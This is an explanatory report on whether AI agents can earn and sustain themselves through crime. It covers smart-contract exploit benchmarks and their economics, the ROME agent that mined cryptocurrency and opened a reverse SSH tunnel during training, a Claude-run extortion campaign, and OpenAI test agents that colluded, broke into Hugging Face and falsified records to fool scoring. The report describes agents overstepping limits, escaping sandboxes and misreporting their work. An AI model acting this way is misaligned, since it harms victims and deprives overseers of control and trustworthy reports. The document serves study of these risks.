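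Zhou went further in The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025), saying that o3-pro stays profitable even if only one scan in 1,000 leads to a real flaw, provided that the flaw appeared within the last 30 days. The paper's text agrees, but the caption to its chart puts the required rate at six in 1,000. The published figures don't support the claim. At one in 1,000, the scan has to start within about 12 hours of the flaw's appearance to break even. With a week's delay, the agent would need about 1.4 flawed contracts per 1,000 if every theft brought in the full $20,000, or about three per 1,000 if thefts brought in around $9,100, the average of A1's 26 successes under the same cap.

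An agent can profit from a hit rate of one in 1,000, but only if it watches new contracts continuously. SCONE-bench's search tested this on contracts that were not chosen for being vulnerable. GPT-5 found a flaw in about one contract in 1,400, with average takings of $1,847 per flaw. Each contract searched therefore brought in $1.30 on average and cost $1.22, for a profit of 8 cents.

Gervais and Zhou also consider a race in which attackers and defenders both have A1 and each side wins half the time. At $3 per scan and one flaw per 1,000 contracts, an attacker breaks even if the average flaw is worth $6,000. A defender who reports a flaw to the project for a bug bounty typically receives 10% of its value, so the average flaw must be worth $60,000 for the defender to break even. An attacker who steals $100,000 can reinvest it in about 33,000 more scans, while a $10,000 bounty for the same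 flaw would fund about 3,300.

This calculation comes close to a mathematical model of the self-funding loop, but it favors the attacker. It leaves out the $3 of other computing costs and assumes that the agent can exploit every flaw it reaches first. It also treats stolen coins as money the thief can spend at once, although they usually need laundering first. The average flaw in SCONE-bench's search was worth less than a third of the $6,000 that the attacker needs.

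### Stronger agents and harder tests in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released EVMbench, a benchmark of 120 flaws from 40 past security audits, with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on exploiting a selection of the flaws, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, which was about six months older, according to The Paypers. Agents did worse at finding flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported that the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found 45.6%. EVMbench's creators concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck.

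Two reviews soon questioned EVMbench. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found at least four flaws that the benchmark rated as highly severe but nobody could exploit in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, pointed out that about 36 of the 40 audits were from before August 2025, so the models may have seen the answers in training. They instead tested agents on 22 real hacks that happened after all the models came out. The best agent spotted the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. Five agents also tried to exploit all 22 contracts, with up to six hours per attempt, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

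Peng and colleagues observed that the agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan. Some gave up after a few failed transactions, and others could not put the necessary steps in order. The agents often found the flaw but could not exploit it, which contradicts EVMbench's conclusion.

In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on 20 contracts that had been hacked through price manipulation. The agent exploited ten, but the testers then noticed that it had been looking up later transactions and copying the real attacker. After they cut off this access, it exploited two. It exploited 14 when they gave it written guidance, but they had based that guidance on the same 20 hacks.

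The agent recognised the underlying flaw even when it failed to exploit it. In several cases it had the right idea but underestimated the profit and gave up. When a16z crypto lowered the profit that counted as a success from $10,000 to $100, the agent persisted longer and succeeded more often. Some of the failures therefore came from misjudging the profit rather than from a lack of technical skill. This is a serious weakness for an agent that lives on its own income, though it is probably temporary.

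CyberChainBench is the broadest comparison of models. For its exploitation test, Huang and colleagues used 200 past hacks and told the agents which function was flawed and what kind of flaw it had. Where they could, they also had the models' safety filters switched off. The score is the share of the real attacker's profit that the agent took, averaged over all cases, so it differs slightly from a success rate.

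| Model | Average share of the real attacker's profit | Simulated takings | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.7% | $57.4 million | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.3% | $25.3 million | $3.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | $45.5 million | $4.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.4% | $24.2 million | $3.51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.6% | $44.7 million | $0.37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.9% | $35.0 million | $0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.2% | $10.7 million | $14.92 |
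| GPT-5.2 | 17.5% | $9.2 million | $0.34 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 12.0% | $7.8 million | $0.54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.6% | $0.2 million | $0.11 |

GPT-5.5's full run cost about $478 and brought in $57.4 million of simulated money. These figures do not represent a return on investment, because every contract in the test was vulnerable and the agent did not have to look for the flaw. The totals also depend heavily on a few large hacks. GPT-5.4 took less than half as much as GPT-5.5, although their average scores are almost the same.

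DeepSeek V4 Pro scored nearly as well as the leading models at about a sixth of GPT-5.5's price. If the model for an A1 scan cost 37 cents instead of $3, with the same chance of success, the agent that started a week late would make about 80 cents per scan instead of losing money. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different tasks, but it suggests that Gervais and Zhou's costs from 2025 are now too high.

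Memorization of past hacks seems to explain only a small part of the scores. Opus 4.7 scored 38.8% on hacks from 2025 onwards, which were too recent to be in the models' training data, compared with 44.9% on older ones.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first withheld from general release, achieved the best result. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 hacks reported after the start of 2026. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next-best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the simulated takings of Anthropic's recent models have doubled every 0.7 months. Epoch AI, a research group outside Anthropic, also concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though its assessment covered software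 in general.

The two results, twelve out of twelve and none out of 110, came less than three months apart. They differ partly because Mythos Preview is a much stronger model than those Peng and colleagues tested. The rest of the difference probably comes from how much help the agents got. Peng and colleagues' agents had to raise the money for an attack themselves, whereas agents in the original SCONE-bench started with a large sum. a16z crypto's experiment suggests that help can make a large difference. But agents in SCONE-bench still have to find the flaw on their own, so the result of none out of 110 is already a poor guide to what the best agents can do. All of these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since.

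### From a score to an income

A benchmark of past hacks omits contracts without flaws, but a real thief has to pay to scan those too. That cost is manageable on average, but the income is very irregular. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, an agent with enough money for 1,000 scans has a 37% chance of running out of money before it scans a flawed one. To satisfy the break-even condition in practice, the agent therefore needs savings or an operator who will cover its losses, as well as a positive expected profit.

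The value of the flaws is just as uneven. In Huang and colleagues' collection, the median hack earned the attacker $49,000, while the average was $2.1 million. The large hacks made the news and entered the databases that researchers use to build benchmarks. An agent that scans obscure new tokens will mostly find flaws like the two from SCONE-bench's search, worth one or two thousand dollars each.

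A1 and SCONE-bench count only gains in the blockchain's own coin, so an agent that steals other tokens has to sell them in the simulated pools. Stolen tokens often sell for much less than their listed price because there are few buyers, as the person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens found. The simulated gains already include that loss, but they don't account for the risk that the pools will have emptied by the time a real agent attacks.

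The tests also leave out rivals, which is a bigger omission. On many blockchains, other people can see a transaction before it becomes final, and automated traders copy profitable ones and try to push their copies through first. An agent attacking a private copy of a blockchain doesn't compete with them. Gervais and Zhou account for competition only by giving the attacker a 50% chance of winning. If ten equally good scanners were competing, each would win a tenth of the time, and the average flaw would have to be worth $30,000 for any of them to break even.

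Some of the competitors will be defenders. The tenfold disadvantage that Gervais and Zhou describe applies to outsiders working for bounties. A project's own team stands to lose everything in the contract, so it has as much reason to scan as a thief, and it needs to check only its own code. Zhou told The Register that teams should run tools like A1 on their own projects continuously. Xiao and colleagues also argue for testing contracts before publication.

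The defence works best before a contract is on the blockchain, because its developers often cannot change it afterwards. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of their 541 cases, and the best agent produced a working repair for about a quarter of those. Abandoned contracts are a particular problem. Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of the first flawed contract they found and had no way to contact those of the second.

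The remaining obstacle is that the model may refuse to help. A1's calculations assume that the model never refuses, and CyberChainBench removed the safety filters where possible, so neither measures what a criminal could do through an ordinary account. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic now blocks potentially malicious hacking more aggressively and exempts defenders it has verified. This probably stops many thefts by agents that rely on the leading companies' models. Such blocking doesn't affect a model that the operator has downloaded, and DeepSeek has generally made its models available for download. The table suggests that a thief who switched from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro would lose only a modest part of the takings and spend less on each attempt.

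### Thefts by agents in the wild

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent stealing from a live smart contract on its own. A1 and the agents in SCONE-bench attacked only copies. Someone did exploit the second of SCONE-bench's new flaws in a real attack, but nothing indicates whether the attacker used AI. The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026) describes an industry panel in August where executives warned that agents would make it worthwhile to rob people with only modest savings, but they named no existing case.

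The lack of a confirmed case of an AI agent stealing on its own proves little, because an agent's transactions are hard to tell from a person's. Human thieves very likely use language models to look for flaws already, since the tools are cheap and contract code is public. But if a person chooses the target and keeps the private key, that person has done much of the work of getting the money and controls all of it.

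The tests also do not show whether an agent would steal without being told to. In every test, researchers told the agent to attack, chose the contracts and paid for the model.

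## ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training

At the end of 2025, a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud-computing company, reported that an AI agent had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The case is therefore more relevant to disobedient agents than any test in which researchers order an agent to steal. But the only detailed first-hand account takes up about a page of *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a long technical report on other matters, and omits most of what a reader would need to work out why the agent did it.

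### What the team was training

ROME is a language model with 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team built it on Alibaba's Qwen3 model to carry out long tasks such as repairing software, running commands on a server or planning a trip.

Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. ROME worked on each task inside a sandbox, issuing commands and seeing the results until it had finished. Automatic tests then checked its work, and the attempt earned a reward only if every test passed. For this stage, the team chose about 2,000 moderately difficult tasks from a pool of about 60,000.

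A reward like this takes no account of how the agent got to the answer. Wang and colleagues divide each attempt into steps that usually end with the use of a tool, and weight each step by

weight = γ^Δ × R

Here R is the reward for the whole attempt, Δ is the number of steps between this one and the end, and γ is a number of at most 1 that reduces the credit for earlier steps. If γ were 0.9, a step taken five steps before the end of a successful attempt would get 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the reward. It would get the same credit whether it repaired the program or did something irrelevant, such as starting a mining program.

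Over enough attempts, these accidents should mostly cancel out, because an irrelevant command turns up about as often in failures as in successes. So the reward better explains why training did not remove the mining than why the mining began. The model must have first tried it for some other reason. It had learned from about a million public code repositories, and Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* offers the plausible guess that its training data included material on mining.

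### What the firewall caught

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall alerted the team to a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker.

The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. Wang and colleagues compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs, they saw the agent start the commands that led to the traffic. The task instructions did not include these actions, and the agent did not need them to complete the tasks.

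The team describes two actions in particular. The agent diverted graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training, to mining. It also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to a computer outside Alibaba. Such a tunnel starts inside a protected network and lets someone outside send commands back in. Firewalls are often stricter about incoming connections than outgoing ones, so the tunnel can defeat much of their protection. The team's sandbox software was supposed to restrict each sandbox's network access, but the team does not explain how the tunnel got through.

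In response, the team hid temptations and traps in ordinary tasks. For example, they nudged an agent that was editing code to change protected system files as a shortcut. They then trained the model on examples of an agent completing such tasks safely. The published results cover coding, tool use and general agent tasks, so they do not show whether this training stopped the mining.

### What the account omits and the press added

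Wang and colleagues do not name a coin or a wallet. They also do not say how much the agent mined, for how long, on how many processors, or what task it had been assigned. The agent may not have earned anything.

The most important missing detail is the wallet address, which mining software normally needs so it can send the coins somewhere. If the agent had created the address and kept the key, that would be strong evidence that it was trying to get money. An address copied from an example in a manual would suggest it was imitating code it had seen, and a stranger's address would suggest somebody else was behind the mining.

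The story reached a wide audience only in March 2026, and several outlets made claims about ROME's motive that are not in the team's report. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. ETV Bharat's *Alibaba's AI Model Autonomously Mined Cryptocurrency And Created Network Tunnels During Training* (2026) attributes to the team the statement that ROME had discovered strategies for acquiring resources. Live Science described the mining as a way to get a high score, which is hard to reconcile with a reward that depended only on passing tests.

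Press accounts of what happened afterwards also differed from the paper. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers had tightened the restrictions on the model, and ETV Bharat reported that they had hardened the sandboxes, but Wang and colleagues describe only the new training data. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) was more cautious than the team about the mining itself, saying only that the agent had "attempted to start mining", while the team wrote that it had observed processors being used for mining. Neither Alibaba nor the researchers immediately answered Axios' questions.

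### Whether the agent was responsible

A commenter in *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested a less exotic explanation, that the agent might have unknowingly installed a malicious software package. The commenter pointed out that a tunnel from the outside is almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to a human attacker who wants to look around and mine cryptocurrency.

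Human criminals have mined cryptocurrency on hijacked Alibaba Cloud machines, as the security company Trend Micro described in *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking*. ROME's practice tasks also came from public software projects, any of which might have relied on a poisoned package. The logs do not rule this out, because the agent runs the command that installs a package, and the installation could produce the same traffic that the firewall detected. Wang and colleagues first suspected an outside attack, so they may well have checked for a poisoned package, but they do not describe doing so.

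It is also unclear which model was involved. The report attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section about preparing data, and the team also used larger models during that preparation to produce examples for ROME to learn from. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* therefore wondered whether one of those larger models had done the mining.

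Another commenter there quoted a post on X, presenting it as a follow-up from Alibaba. According to the post, the model's task was to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and it decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. The post says this happened in an isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it.

If the post is genuine, it explains why the agent chose mining, since hidden miners are a common cause of high processor use. But the post does not explain the tunnel, and it conflicts with the original account, in which the agent connected to an outside computer and diverted processors that were costing the team money. Perhaps the post describes only one of several episodes. Alibaba would also have reason to play the matter down, because China has cracked down on cryptocurrency mining since 2021 and the team mentioned the legal risk.

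An agent probably started the commands, since the team had the logs and no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing story in a report meant to advertise its model. It is much less clear whether the agent was trying to mine cryptocurrency.

### Why an agent might seek resources

The case attracted so much attention because it resembles an old prediction about AI. Money, computing power and the ability to keep running are useful for almost any goal, so agents that plan ahead might all try to get them, even if their goals are very different. Safety researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. They are instrumental because they are a means to something else, and convergent because so many goals lead to them. Semafor linked ROME to this prediction.

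Marino and Juels, whose position paper cites ROME as early evidence of danger, apply the argument to cryptocurrency. An agent can exchange coins for goods, services, computing power or human help, so having them makes many goals easier to reach. Marino and Juels conclude that developers should treat mere access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability and test for it before releasing a model.

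The argument shows that resources would be useful to an agent with goals, but not that training produces agents that plan far enough ahead to seek them, or that such an agent would accept the risk of getting caught. A model trained on short tasks might pursue nothing beyond the current task. It might also have learned to respect limits that make some resources not worth taking.

Wang and colleagues call the agent's actions "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use". The phrase is ambiguous, because a side effect is incidental but an agent takes an instrumental action for a purpose. In the LessWrong discussion, some readers took "instrumental" as a reference to convergent goals and others as a loose word for a by-product. One commenter reported that an AI detector had classed the passage as machine-written. If the detector was right, the word "instrumental" is even weaker evidence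 of what the team believed.

The side-effect explanation fits the known facts better. ROME could not have used mined coins to pass a software test, and a training episode is too short for mining to earn much. Mining also makes little sense as a way to gain computing power, because it tied up the processors ROME was already using, which were among the most valuable available. A longer-term plan could explain the mining only if the agent had a wallet it could reach after the episode ended, and there is no sign of one.

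An OpenAI agent provides a clearer example of resource-seeking. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, the agent needed to pay a transaction fee to complete a task during a test, so it looked for accounts whose secret recovery phrases were public and took the money from there. This suggests that an agent may steal without being ordered to if it needs a small sum to finish its task. That is a more modest finding than a general desire for wealth, but it makes the concern about disobedient agents realistic.

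### What mining pays, and who bears the cost

Some blockchains use mining to decide who adds the next batch of entries. Computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the network's computing power. Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that outperform graphics processors, and Ethereum abandoned mining in 2022, so miners with graphics processors now mostly mine smaller coins.

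Competition keeps the income from these coins low. If mining a coin brings in more than the electricity costs, people with idle processors will start mining it, and everyone's share of the reward will shrink. Income therefore tends to fall towards what efficient miners pay for electricity. Anyone who rents a processor also pays for the chip, the building and the provider's profit.

An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, draws about 0.7 kilowatts at full load, which costs about 7 cents an hour if electricity is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If mining earned just enough to cover that electricity, it would bring in about 7 cents an hour from a processor that could rent for $2 an hour, a fairly low price by 2025 standards.

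| Who is mining | Cost per hour | Coins mined per hour | Result per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone renting the processor | $2.00 | $0.07 | loss of $1.93 |
| The owner of an idle processor | $0.07 | $0.07 | about zero |
| Someone using a hijacked processor | $0.00 | $0.07 | gain of $0.07 |

Coin prices and rents change, but even if the rent fell to 50 cents and the income rose to 20 cents, the renter would lose 60% of the rent. An owner with very cheap electricity can make a profit, and so can someone who starts mining a new coin before others notice it. An agent that has to rent its hardware can't rely on either, so it profits from mining only if someone else bears the cost.

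The theft also costs the owner far more than it earns the thief. With the same numbers, a thousand hijacked processors would mine $1,680 worth of coins in a day, while their owner would lose $48,000 worth of computing time. Trend Micro notes that mining also slows the victim's other work.

The $1,680 is close to the average value of the new flaws that GPT-5 found in smart contracts, so mining could be a useful income for a thief with access to a large data centre. It earns much less on a small scale. An agent that costs a dollar an hour to run would need about 14 hijacked processors, mining day and night, to meet the break-even condition. With that many, it would usually do better to run its own model on one of them instead of paying someone else to run it. A model of ROME's size fits on a single H100.

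### How far the case goes towards the full claim

ROME shows part of the first step, earning. The agent apparently used computing power to try to obtain coins without being told to, but there is no record that it received any. There is no evidence for the second step, because nobody has identified a wallet, let alone one that the agent controlled. Retellings as late as October 2026, such as InternetUA's *Брехня, фальсифікації та майнінг* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, identify no wallet and give no amount.

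The agent is not known to have laundered any coins, although mining would have made laundering easier. Newly mined coins have no previous owner, so an investigator cannot trace them back to a theft on the blockchain. The evidence of the crime is on the victim's servers and electricity bill.

ROME also bought nothing. Alibaba supplied the processors, the electricity and the model, and the agent lost all three when the team ended the run. Probing the internal network and opening the tunnel might count as an attack, but mined coins did not pay for either, so this was not a case of one crime funding the next. To sustain itself by mining, an agent would have to keep breaking into other people's computers faster than the owners removed it. Agents have since broken into outside systems, but no one has reported an agent doing so to mine cryptocurrency.

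## Attacks run by AI agents: a data-extortion campaign and the Hugging Face break-in

AI agents have attacked real organisations both on a criminal's behalf and without anyone telling them to. In 2025, a criminal used Anthropic's Claude against at least 17 organisations, stealing data and demanding bitcoin to keep it private. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents did much of the skilled work in both cases. But nobody has shown that the criminal was paid, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not seeking money.

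### The extortion campaign of 2025

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the criminal worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write software and run commands on a computer. The victims, all attacked within about a month, included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude copied sensitive data rather than locking files as ransomware would, and the criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victim paid between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Anthropic writes elsewhere in the report that some demands exceeded $500,000.

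The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, which included a false story about authorised security testing, preferred methods and guidance on which targets to put first. Claude made many of the remaining decisions, including how to get into each network and which data to take. It read the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted figures from those records. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing the individuals named in it.

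It is harder to tell how closely the criminal supervised all this. Anthropic writes that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", but also describes its role during the break-ins as real-time assistance and guidance, which suggests a person was often at the keyboard. In one sample session summary, the criminal gives Claude the access details for a company's network and tells it to move on to the next victim when it has finished. Anthropic simulated these samples for publication, so they are only a rough guide to what happened.

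Anthropic does not report that any victim paid, and it describes no laundering. One of the simulated plans mentions a prepared cryptocurrency wallet, but Anthropic does not identify who held the key. Anthropic could see what the criminal asked Claude to do, but a ransom would have gone to a bitcoin address outside its systems. The case therefore shows an attempt at the first step, earning, but provides no evidence that the attempt succeeded or that an agent held or laundered any money.

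The fifth step, attack, is the best documented, but Claude did not carry it out alone. A person started the campaign and set its priorities. That person also had the accounts through which Claude ran, so Claude did not have to buy anything. The campaign moved from victim to victim, but there is no sign that one victim's money paid for the attack on the next. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts. An agent that funded itself with ransoms would risk the same ban unless it ran on a model that nobody could withdraw.

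### Criminal attacks with less supervision

Google described a more autonomous operation in November 2026, though it is not known to have involved extortion. Google's analysts found an exposed server running a group of agents connected to several language models, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The agents studied security updates for popular web applications to find the flaws they fixed, then wrote and launched attacks on those flaws. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate this work "without a human in the loop".

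A person still built the system and gave it access to the models, and a note in the settings called it a pilot. A person may also have chosen the kind of target, since the victims' data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Even so, the agents came closer to carrying out the attack step by themselves than Claude did in 2025.

Other criminals choose the victim and leave the rest to the agent. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a case described by the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it how. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. CrowdStrike also says it is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to agents. The Argentine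 case is better evidence than this count, because CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups and doesn't specify how much they delegate.

Infrawatch, another security company, found agent-based attack software on 8,105 computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The same caution applies to this figure. The article notes that these programs began as legitimate tools for testing an organisation's defences, and some of the computers probably belong to people who still use them that way.

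The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has less reason to exaggerate. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post from November, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were combining this testing software with cheap downloadable models, or with access to better ones from illegal resellers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC also said none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". But agents now search more thoroughly than people, work faster and cost little to run. They also generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

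All of this concerns people who use agents as tools. The FBI has also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using ARTEX, the most prominent of the attack programs. In its annual review, the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

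A study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 gives some idea of where this started. The most common use of AI was making attack tools such as malware, which about 67% of the accounts did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Someone who asks a model for malware may still carry out the attack personally. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, and it ended before the rise that the NCSC describes.

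### What a break-in costs

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), published on 1 December 2026, suggests that the agent's running costs would be a small part of an extortionist's budget. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and did not deliberately plant a way through them. It told the agents to take control of the research department's systems and gave them no further help. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

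If every attempt on a real organisation cost $168, an agent would meet the break-even condition if about one attempt in 450 brought in $75,000, the smallest demand in the 2025 campaign. That payment is far larger than the one or two thousand dollars that each flaw agents found in obscure smart contracts was worth, but it is harder to collect. A smart contract pays out automatically, whereas an extortionist has to persuade an organisation to send money, and the victim can then give the police the address it paid. The $168 also leaves out the cost of laundering the ransom.

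AISI's network was in some ways easier to attack than many real ones. It had no security staff watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The NCSC called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, the cost fell by more than half from one model to the next, so price is unlikely to hold attackers back for long.

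### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face case began with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. The most important ones ran an unreleased research model. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to see what they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

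Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). One agent with an impossible task left a message in a software store that the other agents could reach, and more than 50 had joined the conversation within a few hours. Agents had created a similar message board in May, during training. OpenAI had wiped it in early July while repairing the store, without understanding what it was, and the agents then built another.

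*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. Some joined experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information.

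On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack, reaching several parts of the company's infrastructure and obtaining some private data before Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents also went on to attack OpenAI and had full control of one of its research clusters by 19 July, when a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July.

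Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that the scoring system would also check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI puts more emphasis on cheating by looking up solutions online, which it calls "a primary driver". Some agents did look for solutions, but OpenAI also writes that many kept attacking days after they had found the correct flag, which fits the explanation about scoring better. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that worried the agents, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

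No one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI describes the outcome as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some of the agents noted in their reasoning that they were probably not authorised to attack. They joined in because they expected the attack to help the group cheat, and because they were inclined to help other agents.

This is far better evidence of disobedience than ROME's mining, because outsiders read the agents' messages and reasoning. But Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI analysis agents, which they warn were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information. The exact numbers may be somewhat off, but OpenAI's own account agrees on the main events.

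The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Wijk and colleagues' examples were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring system rather than people. But a similar technique might help an agent hide income from its operator.

AISI's agents have done something similar to OpenAI's. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations by agents in its own security tests. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

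### Attacks that need no money

The extortionist wanted bitcoin and would have kept whatever the victims paid. Nobody stood to gain from the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents needed no money to carry it out because OpenAI was paying for their computing. No person chose the target or steered the agents, so that attack meets the hardest part of the fifth step. But the agents did not buy what they used, and there is no evidence that they earned, held or laundered anything.

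The agents' dependence on OpenAI became obvious on 12 July, when many of their runs ended, including those of all the attack's central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues had identified. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The investigators do not know why so many runs stopped at once, but the agents had no servers of their own. To continue after such a shutdown, a self-funding agent would need to have already paid for servers elsewhere.

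An agent might instead steal computing resources. During the incident, OpenAI's agents also took over a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it to reach the internet more easily. They did this without passing an identity check or paying a bill, although the models still ran on OpenAI's hardware.

Human criminals already steal access to models on a large scale. Help Net Security describes cases from 2026 in which attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases. Some of the stolen access goes to resellers. An agent that could steal access itself would not need to earn or launder money while the access lasted, though that might not be long. In one case, a botnet used stolen credentials to send millions of requests to language models and lost its access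 after about 24 hours.

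## Paying for servers without a human: EternalSeedBox and RepliBench

Stolen servers and stolen access to models last only until the victim notices. An agent that runs for months therefore has to pay for at least some of what it uses, which is the fourth of the six steps. Software can already make these payments without a human if the seller takes cryptocurrency and asks few questions. It is much less clear that an agent could earn enough to keep paying, or that its copies would survive a serious attempt to shut them down.

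### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues call an AI system that keeps itself running in this way a self-sovereign agent. It gets and spends the resources it needs without people's continuing involvement. They assume that a developer gives it a lasting goal, such as making money, and that it never changes that goal. They describe four levels of independence:

1. A tool-using agent runs on accounts, computers and money that an operator provides, and stops when the operator withdraws them.
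2. A self-funding agent controls its own money and earns at least as much as it spends. It still depends on one machine or account, and closing that ends the agent however rich it is.
3. A replicating agent can rent new servers and copy its keys, memory and instructions onto them, so it survives the loss of any one server.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent also rewrites its own strategy and code when markets or platform rules change, and tests each change before adopting it.

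To reach level 2, an agent has to meet the break-even condition, which Qu and colleagues write as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

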